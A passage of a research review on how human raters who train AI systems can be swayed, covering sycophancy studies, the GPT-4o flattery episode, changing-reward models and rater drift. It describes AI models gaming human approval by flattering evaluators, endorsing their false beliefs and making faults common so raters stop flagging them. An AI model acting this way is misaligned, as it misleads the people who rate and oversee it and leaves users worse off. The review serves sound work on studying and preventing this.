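Replacing evaluators protects well against a gradual change in their standards, because newcomers haven't spent months reading one AI's answers. It does much less to protect individual ratings. A new evaluator reads the same outputs and also judges them when their influence is strongest, so if the style appeals to people in general, it will win about 60% of her comparisons too.

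New evaluators may even be easier to mislead. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants became warier of the AI from one question to the next, and a developer who keeps replacing evaluators loses the people who have gained that experience. No study discussed here has compared rotating evaluators with keeping experienced ones for rating work.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update, and users complained that the chatbot flattered them. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the company had tried the new version on a small share of its users, many people who were new to that version, and compared their reactions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers had said that the model seemed slightly "off", but the positive user ratings persuaded the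 company to launch it.

The users in that trial were new to the model, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' doubts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's further admission that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal.

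This evidence is about users, who rate whatever they like, and trained evaluators with guidelines might have been harder to please. Some people did notice, but they were testers whom the company had asked to judge the model's tone and style. Having a different task may have helped them more than being new to the model would have.

### Rating again later

Asking an evaluator to rate an answer again a week later, after its influence has faded, would probably produce the same rating unless she had new information. She would have forgotten most of the answer, so she would need to reread it and would see the same confident summary and the same ten facts.

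The evaluator needs to learn what happened when someone relied on the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. Each of 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. The researchers then told the buyers whether their purchase met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again.

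The researchers compared two versions of the chatbot, one trained on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a likely outcome. Another language model played the evaluators during training and simulated the outcomes.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight away (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Real benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
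|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two chatbots the same right after the conversation, and the ratings differed only once shoppers found out what they had bought. Because real people gave these ratings, they are good evidence that immediate approval can hide large differences in usefulness. The training is weaker evidence about human raters, because it used a model in their place.

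Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can help even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as the AI's answer can't influence the simulation. A chatbot that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution gains nothing if the simulator checks the real specifications. This method suits products with listed features, but a simulator would struggle to predict whether career advice or a summary of a contested policy will serve someone well.

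To correct the reward model, later ratings would also have to replace most of the early ones. Suppose half the ratings in the worked example came from evaluators who had learned the outcome and no longer preferred either style. The style evaluators initially preferred would still win 55% of all comparisons, and with T = 0.1 it would appear in about 45% of outputs. To keep it below 20%, about four-fifths of the ratings would have to come from evaluators with no preference.

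Many outcomes never become visible. The shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so if the chatbot had put any of them off a suitable product, they couldn't have known to rate the chatbot lower. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices worked on complex problems with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They did better with the correcting chatbot but rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no sign that a chatbot was agreeing with them too readily. Using both apparently didn't show them which one had helped more.

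Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

In a small number of conversations, Sharma and colleagues could see what users did next. Some had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, for instance by ending relationships or moving house, and most of them still held those beliefs. A second rating can correct the first only if the person has discovered the mistake. The researchers could see regret only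 when someone expressed it in the same conversation, so they may have missed people who changed their minds later.

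## Appealing to what evaluators already believe

The persuasion experiments measured how far an AI could move people's views towards its own position. But an AI can also earn a good rating by fitting its answer to what the evaluator already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks an AI why. If the AI corrects her, a high rating may depend on her changing her mind within a few minutes. If it gives a plausible explanation instead, she can keep her belief and still rate the answer highly.

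### Which version of the person gives the score

The usual mathematics of training assumes that a person's preferences stay the same, so that each action by the AI has one fixed score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the person is in some cognitive state θ at each step, which covers beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the same action can get different scores in different states. The AI's actions can also change the state. A developer who wants the AI to score well must therefore decide which version of the person does the scoring:

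real-time total = sum over t of R(θ_t, a_t)

initial total = sum over t of R(θ_0, a_t)

final total = sum over t of R(θ_H, a_t)

Here a_t is the AI's action at step t, R(θ, a) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a, and H marks the end of the interaction.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Bob. In each round, the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores such material at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and the believer scores it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three rounds give these totals:

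| Whose judgment counts | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Influence |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leaving him alone |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 | Influence |

When Bob scores each moment as it comes, influencing him benefits the AI only from the third round, because the AI must first make up for his initial dislike. But when he scores everything at the end, influence benefits the AI even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to scoring at the end, since evaluators judge an answer after reading it. They suggest this is why training can produce flattery, an authoritative tone and the hiding of information.

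Scoring by the initial Bob removes the reward for influence in this example, but not the reward for agreement. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that developers train on the current preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would learn to encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later.

The model also shows why a rule against influence would miss sycophancy. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone if the person's states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the evaluator who blames sugar scores agreement at +1, a correction at −1 and silence at 0. An AI that always agrees leaves her belief unchanged, so it doesn't influence her in this sense, but it gets the highest possible score.

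Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which every version of the person must prefer the AI's behavior to its doing nothing. In the sugar example, this would rule out agreement, because a better-informed version of the evaluator would object to it. It would also rule out the correction, because the present version objects to that, leaving the AI only silence. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in several of their own examples.

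### Why stubborn evaluators don't help

Evidence that beliefs are hard to change gives no protection here, and it may even point the wrong way. Suppose evaluators mark an answer down according to how far it is from their own view once they have read it. The weighting rule from the campaign studies says that a message moves someone a fraction w of the distance between the old view and the message, so

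rating = quality − c × (1 − w) × distance

where c is the cost of each point of disagreement. Imagine an evaluator who rates a true claim at 30 out of 100, while an accurate answer supports it at 80. If c is 0.02 rating points, the accurate answer loses 1 point with an evaluator who can't be moved at all, and 0.7 with one who moves 30% of the way. An answer that endorses her view loses nothing in either case. The harder she is to persuade, the more the accurate answer suffers.

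Stable beliefs make evaluators harder to persuade, as the optimist argument holds, but they also tie ratings to what evaluators believe, which may be false. A reward model can learn stable beliefs more easily, since ratings from January still reflect what the evaluator believes in June. All this assumes that people give lower ratings to responses they disagree with, which researchers have tested in several ways.

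### Ratings of an AI that agrees

Much of the early evidence came from AI models' behavior and from existing ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), as summarized in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), showed that models changed correct answers under pressure and gave more favorable feedback on work that users claimed as their own. It also found that human preference data can favor responses that agree with the user, even when they are no more truthful.

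Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on people directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing ones where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

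They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the affirming version compared with the disapproving one, in points on 7-point scales.

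| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the reply's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the live chat, ratings of the affirming chatbot averaged 0.46 points higher, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation between people of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen rating of the affirming chatbot would therefore be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference in the earlier worked example, where hard optimization raised the share of preferred outputs to 86%. An evaluator who reads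 both answers side by side might react differently, since the contrast could make the flattery more obvious.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so their design doesn't show whether agreement raised ratings or disapproval lowered them. This hardly matters for a reward model trained on comparisons, because it learns only the gap between two answers. It matters more for predicting what a trained AI will do, because an AI that gets higher ratings by not criticizing users may stop well short of open flattery.

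Two later studies suggest that most of the gain comes from avoiding criticism. Naveed and Fain instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth version without instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But 200 people who discussed three policy questions with these chatbots found the accuracy-first version the least respectful and satisfying. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

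*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested how people judge replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then generally fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. Participants also perceived more flattery at each higher level. A dislike of flattery therefore limits how far an optimizer can take it, but mild agreement remains the best strategy and is harder to notice.

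OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company later withdrew, went past that limit.

### What agreement does to certainty

An AI that agrees with people also changes their beliefs, mostly by strengthening them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants talked with a chatbot that validated their view or one that challenged it. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are much smaller than the 13 points an AI can achieve by arguing for its own position.

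Approval followed agreement much more closely. People consistently preferred the validating chatbot and chose to use it. They also saw it as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the affirming AI "objective" or "honest" too. Telling evaluators to reward objectivity may strengthen their preference for agreement, because people often don't notice a slant they share.

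The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chatbot. In the opinion study by Naveed and Fain, the chatbot's instructions likewise changed people's ratings of it without significantly changing how often they revised their opinions. That study had only about 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference in opinions. People who talked with the accuracy-first chatbot were also more likely to lose confidence in their view. Still, both studies suggest that what makes people approve of an AI differs from what changes their beliefs.

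A preference for agreement may also affect how people take criticism from others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and concluded that sycophantic AI changes how users approach their closest relationships (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). Nobody has tested whether sycophantic AI also makes evaluators less patient with answers that contradict them.

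### Length, confidence and polish

Evaluators also have beliefs about what a good answer looks like, and an AI can match those as easily as it can match their opinions. Most people expect a knowledgeable answer to be thorough, assured and well written. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, participants rated an AI's arguments lower when it had to be brief and slow. Participants probably already saw detail as a sign of quality, so the AI didn't have to teach them that.

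Evaluators may also reward a confident tone, as in the earlier example of the medical answer. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, attributes this kind of mistake to habits from ordinary conversation, where listeners use a speaker's confidence to help decide how much to change their minds. It also notes that users typically underestimate how much a chatbot's answers flatter them.

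The evidence on a friendly tone is weaker. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or on people's judgment of the conflict. But training an AI to sound friendlier may also make it agree more with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after such training. The models answered the same questions with and without a line in which the user stated a wrong answer, which separated errors caused by the user's belief from ordinary mistakes.

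### Signing a petition without a change of mind

The two British petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* are the clearest evidence that approval and belief can diverge. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their details on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

In the first experiment, the conversation made participants 12.8 pp more likely to sign the petition than a control group that discussed something unrelated. In the second, the increase was 19.7 pp on average and 23.7 pp for the most effective instructions, which let the AI combine seven strategies. Attitudes towards the petition moved by only 0.15 SD in that experiment.

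The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures compare conditions, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also imprecise because there were so few conditions, and the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

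Experiments that compared instructions directly are more convincing. In the first, telling the AI to present information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, presenting information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, raising them by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 points for helping people plan when and how to act.

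An exploratory analysis found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. The researchers checked that the attitude result wasn't simply due to supporters already being at the top of the scale. Supporters plausibly needed only a prompt to act on the reasons they already had. The researchers compare the two effects to persuading voters and getting supporters to the polls.

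### Is a rating an attitude or an action?

Rating an answer is in some ways like signing a petition. An evaluator comparing two answers makes a single recorded choice, and a small influence can decide it if she has no strong preference. If she already agrees with an answer's conclusion, as the petition's supporters did, she needs little persuasion to approve of it.

But people can easily decline to sign a petition. An evaluator must choose one answer or the other, and she doesn't have to give her name or accept unwanted emails, so the AI has no reluctance to overcome. Strategies such as planning when to act have no obvious use in an evaluation. Ratings also respond to some of the same factors that change attitudes, such as the length and speed of an AI's replies.

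A rating is therefore probably closer to an attitude, but it is an attitude towards the answer, whereas persuasion studies usually measure attitudes towards the subject. Someone can leave a conversation about gun control with her opinion on the issue unchanged and a much better opinion of the AI, and her rating reflects her opinion of the AI. The petition experiments don't measure ratings, but they are a good reason not to use changes in belief as a substitute for an unmeasured outcome.

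### What would protect the ratings

An AI can tailor its agreement to one evaluator only if it has some clue about what she thinks. A developer could remove her stated opinions from a request before the AI answers, or compare answers with and without them, as research on warm models did. Neither would help with beliefs that most evaluators share, since an AI can learn those in training.

Having someone other than the user judge the AI's answers should help more. The Reddit community had no stake in the disputes it judged, and it recognized wrongdoing that the AI models excused. Evaluators who judge other people's conversations are in a similar position, so flattery of the user shouldn't appeal to them as directly. But they have their own views on politics or medicine, and an AI can still appeal to the views they share.

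Naveed and Fain found that a developer can make a chatbot much more accurate by instructing it to be, but that people then rate it lower. Continuing to train the chatbot on those ratings would tend to undo the instruction's effect. The training score therefore has to reward accuracy using something other than approval, such as an answer key, a check of sources or the outcome for the user. In the study's second task, people used the chatbots' feedback to revise emails, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between the four versions. A score based on the emails alone would at least not have penalized the accurate chatbot.

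Agreeing with evaluators does less harm when they are knowledgeable, because their beliefs are more often true. But an AI that always agrees with its evaluators can be no more accurate than they are. This limit matters most on questions where developers hope the AI knows more than the people judging it.

Warnings may be more useful to evaluators than to ordinary users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity, the quality of its replies, and how far people felt in the right about a conflict. The labels changed how people saw the AI but not how far it influenced them, which is discouraging for users who want advice. But a rating records how someone sees the AI, so a label might improve evaluators' ratings even if it doesn't protect their beliefs.

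## How raters' judgments drift over long labeling campaigns

The optimist argument holds that evaluators' standards stay roughly the same. Records of people who rate for weeks or years test that claim more directly than persuasion experiments do, because standards can change without anyone arguing for the change. Rater drift is a gradual change in how a rater applies the same standard. For example, an evaluator may have drifted if she gives the same dull but accurate answer 5 out of 10 in January and 7 in April under the same guidelines.

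### Drift, inconsistency and turnover

She may also just be inconsistent. A simple model separates the two:

score = quality − severity at time t + random error

Inconsistency is the random error. Drift is a change in severity, which moves many scores the same way, so it doesn't average out.

A new rater can produce what looks like drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three people judged whether texts expressed stigma, and one of them joined only for the third round. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatizing, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The average for all three is about 40%, compared with 27% for the returning pair. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that standards had moved by 13 points, even if no rater had changed. The sample was small, but developers of any labeling campaign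 need to know who gave each rating.

### Scores that rise without better answers

Suppose a developer's raters give an AI's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10 in January and give a new version's answers an average of 6.8 in April. The team has also mixed 225 of the January answers, unmarked, into the April queue, and the same raters now give them 6.5 instead of 6.0. Those answers haven't changed, so the raters have become 0.5 points more lenient, and only 0.3 points of the 0.8-point increase come from improvement in the AI.

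If two scores for the same answer typically differ by 1.5 points from inconsistency alone, the estimate of leniency has a standard error of 0.1 (1.5 divided by the square root of 225). The drift is therefore roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points, and the real improvement could be close to zero.

Repeated items can also reveal drift in yes-or-no verdicts, if the developer counts the changes in each direction. If a rater changes her verdict on 26 of 100 repeated answers, 13 from bad to good and 13 from good to bad, she is inconsistent but has not drifted. If 22 go from bad to good and only 4 the other way, she has become more lenient, because chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. Her agreement with her earlier labels is 74% in both cases, so the agreement rate alone can't show drift.

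Gold-standard items, which experts have scored in advance, measure how far a rater's judgments currently are from the experts'. Using these items throughout a campaign shows whether the gap is growing. They also identify raters who were wrong from the start, which repeated items would not.

Exam researchers go further and estimate each rater's severity statistically. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, did this with a Rasch model, a family of models that put people, tasks and raters on one scale. For a pass-or-fail verdict, a version with changing severity is

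ln(odds of a pass) = quality − difficulty of the task − severity of this rater at time t

If a rater's severity falls by 0.5 on this scale, the odds of a pass rise by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, so an answer that used to pass half the time now passes 62% of the time.

If every rater becomes more lenient by the same amount between two periods while answer quality stays the same, the data look the same as if the answers had improved and the raters had not changed. The model can distinguish these cases only if some items appear in both periods.

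### What exam and annotation records show

Large exams provide the best evidence that drift can stay small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* covers several rounds of an American school test. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly more severe on short answers in English. On essays they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. These results show drift under the training and monitoring that testing companies give their raters, and Measurement Inc. is itself a testing company.

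The essay result is still a reason for caution. A total score can stay the same because raters have become more generous on one trait and harsher on another, even as the ranking of two essays with different strengths changes.

Researchers who label text for language technology have checked their annotators' consistency over time much less. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. They then had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. People gave the same label 74.2% of the time overall, and at most 80.5% of the time on any one task. Different people agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so agreement would probably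 be higher on ordinary ones.

Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that varied the time between repeated judgments, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew. Random error alone would not depend on the gap. The decline could come from drift, or from people remembering their earlier answers when the gap is short.

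Clear rules and expertise can make judgments almost perfectly stable. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one expert who corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents. When the same wording recurred weeks or months later, the expert's labels matched the earlier ones more than 99% of the time. The documents are formulaic, which makes consistency easy, and judgments of helpfulness lack rules like those of grammar.

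Raters' judgments sometimes shift abruptly rather than gradually. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators marked which examples annoyed them. Eighty items appeared twice without being flagged as repeats, and the annotators gave 61 and 67 of them the same label both times. One annotator labeled 5.6% of examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The 80 repeats could hardly have revealed this shift, since a rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four of their labels.

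### When examples become rare or common

A rater's standard can also shift when the mix of items changes. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which people judged long series of items and the researchers changed how often a certain kind appeared. In the simplest, students saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a constant mix didn't change their standard.

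The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. As the bad proposals became rare, people rejected ambiguous ones they would have approved before. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift, and neither did telling them to be consistent or paying them for consistency. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the effect reversed and people became less likely to call a given dot blue.

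If harmful answers become rare as an AI improves, raters may begin to flag borderline ones. The developer would then underestimate the AI's progress, and further training might make it needlessly cautious. But if nearly every answer exaggerates a little, raters may reserve the word "exaggerated" for the worst cases. An AI could then avoid being marked down for a fault by making it common, and training could push it to do so. Levari and colleagues tested rising prevalence only with dots, so this second possibility has much less support than the first.

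Rarity can lead people to widen a category, but it can also make them more reluctant to say that a target is there. People who search for rare targets, such as signs of cancer in screening images, typically miss more of them for this reason. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the two effects, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that feedback after each judgment can change which one appears. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also reports that the disease rate and the feedback in one set of images affect decisions about the next. To predict which way raters will drift, a developer therefore needs to know what feedback they get as well as how common each answer is.

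### Working beside an AI

Developers increasingly speed up labeling by having an AI suggest a label that a person accepts or changes. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) tested this on videos in which people marked where an unusual event began and ended. Annotators who saw AI suggestions agreed with each other slightly more than those who didn't (0.67 compared with 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They could have made fewer careless errors, or they could all have moved towards the AI's suggestions. The researchers also compared labels with a consensus, but they built it from the annotators' own labels, so it would have shifted too if most annotators followed the AI.

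In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used a task with a known answer. Participants diagnosed a disease from images of fictional tissue samples, using a rule such as whether dark cells outnumbered light ones. A simulated AI gave some of them advice that was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark. These samples weren't especially hard, since people without the AI got about 94% of them right.

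The second and third experiments then took the AI away. The table gives error rates on the type of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and phase | Group that began with the AI | Group that began alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second, first phase | 35% (with AI) | 6% (alone) |
| Second, later phase | 18% (alone) | 5% (alone) |
| Third, first phase | 37% (with AI) | 7% (alone) |
| Third, later phase | 33% (alone) | 37% (with AI) |

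People kept making the AI's mistake after its advice stopped. They also extended it to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, participants who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for those who had not. Practicing alone first did not protect people (last row). Noticing that the AI made mistakes, which 81% of participants in the third experiment did, gave no protection either.

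Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have stopped looking closely and been slow to start again. This matters for evaluators because a break might end careless habits but leave a learned rule in place. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because the phase without AI came in the same session. They show an effect that lasted minutes after the advice stopped, so the researchers' description of it as "long term" goes beyond the evidence.

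A later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, reports that warning people about AI error reduced how much of the bias they adopted. It also describes clinicians who unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, so the effect may not be limited to students and online volunteers.

### The loop from people to AI and back

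*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and back to people. The first participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad on average, but people said "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers said "sad" 65% of the time.

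New participants then did the task with this network. They began without a bias, saying "sad" 49.9% of the time. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot measured the first answer, which participants gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. These first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time over the whole session and 61.4% in the last block. By contrast, people who had worked alone lost most of their early bias with practice.

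The bias did not grow in a chain where people learned from other people. Part of the difference came from how people regarded the AI, because the bias grew less when the researchers presented the network's answers as a human's. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments, so whether an AI biases raters depends on the errors it makes.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human labels were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it labeled every set sad, because the tilt was the only pattern to learn.

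### Little public evidence from preference labeling

Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou studied rater severity in a Finnish speaking test over ten years, with 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. No comparable public record exists for the people who compare AI answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common problems of preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, but gives no figures.

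Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets that do allow some checking. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. In PRISM, when the same person scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where the paired requests were only similar, the figure was 36%. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

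This is inconsistency, and the researchers report no trend over time, but they argue that it skews ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself and will look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing the less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

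Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters' judgments might drift in the same direction because labeling distressing material under pressure leads them to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. The paper has no data from raters, and most of its evidence of strain is about content moderators. Its most direct prediction, that the preference grows with exposure, can only be tested with records that AI companies hold.

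### Noise, or a direction to push?

Some drift can't affect training at all. If an evaluator has become more lenient by an amount L and compares two answers in one sitting, L cancels:

(quality of A + L) − (quality of B + L) = quality of A − quality of B

So general leniency affects separate scores but not comparisons between two answers. In the January and April example, suppose the April answers were also longer. A reward model trained on both months' scores could attribute the half point from lenient raters to length, and training against that model would then make answers even longer.

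Drift in what raters value still affects their choices when they compare answers. An evaluator who has come to care more about polish and less about accuracy will choose differently between a polished answer and an accurate one. The essay raters who became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others had changed in this way, though the total hardly moved.

Like other biases, such changes survive averaging only if raters share them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the share of comparisons that a certain kind of answer wins as

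p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is its share without drift, f is the fraction of judgments that drift affects, and δ is the shift in those judgments. If 20% of judgments shift by 15 points the same way, an answer that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%, and the gap in reward is about 0.12. With the hard optimization of the earlier worked example (T = 0.1), that would raise a style from 10% of outputs to about 27%.

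A shift that raters share matters more when their judgments are also inconsistent. Suppose attentive raters prefer the better of two answers 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10 in log-odds, and tired raters only 60%, a gap of 0.41. If a favored style adds 0.12 for both groups, it counts for about a ninth as much as quality among attentive raters and almost a third as much among tired ones. A reward model trained on tired raters' judgments would therefore give the AI more reason to choose style over substance. Glickman and Sharot's network showed a stronger form of this effect when it had only random labels to learn from.

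Most causes of rater drift, such as fatigue, practice or a new colleague, would shift ratings whatever the AI wrote, so an optimizer gains from them only by luck. The exceptions are the mix of answers and the AI's suggestions, because the AI produces both. An evaluator who reads mostly one AI's answers may also come to see them as normal, as the accumulation model predicts. This drift can reinforce itself, since answers that raters favor become more common and then shape what raters expect. Experiments on faces, dots and tissue samples support each link separately, but nobody has shown the full loop in the ratings that train a language model.

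### What recalibration achieves

Recalibration means bringing raters back to a common standard, usually by having them score gold items, showing them where they differ and adjusting scores for any remaining differences. In the January and April example, subtracting 0.5 from every April score would make the April scores comparable with January's. This would not correct for a change in what raters value, which a developer would have to measure separately for accuracy, tone, length and any other criteria in the guidelines.

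Reminding raters to apply the same standard probably achieves little, since Levari's participants shifted theirs even when the researchers paid them not to. Changing what raters see looks more promising. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* presented items from all periods in random order, so drift affected every group alike and comparisons between groups were more trustworthy than absolute rates. A developer can similarly mix answers from old and new versions in each session. It can also have raters record a verdict before they see any AI suggestion, although Glickman and Sharot's participants did this and still drifted.

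Gold items also become outdated. A set of answers from January contains none of the habits the AI picked up by April, so a rater can score it perfectly and still be misled by them. Replacing the set with answers that current raters agree on is worse, because any drift they share then becomes the standard. A developer needs to have experts who have not spent the campaign reading the AI's output score the new items, and to keep some old items for comparison.

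Raters must not be able to tell which items are checks, or they may apply the old standard to those and the new one to everything else. In a campaign of 10,000 ratings a month, the 225 hidden repeats in the example would take up only about 2% of the work.

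## Which people are moved most

Almost every effect described so far is an average, which can hide a minority of people who moved much further than the rest. An average shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 2 points, or that 5% of people moved 40 points and the others didn't move.

### Why nobody can see one person's effect

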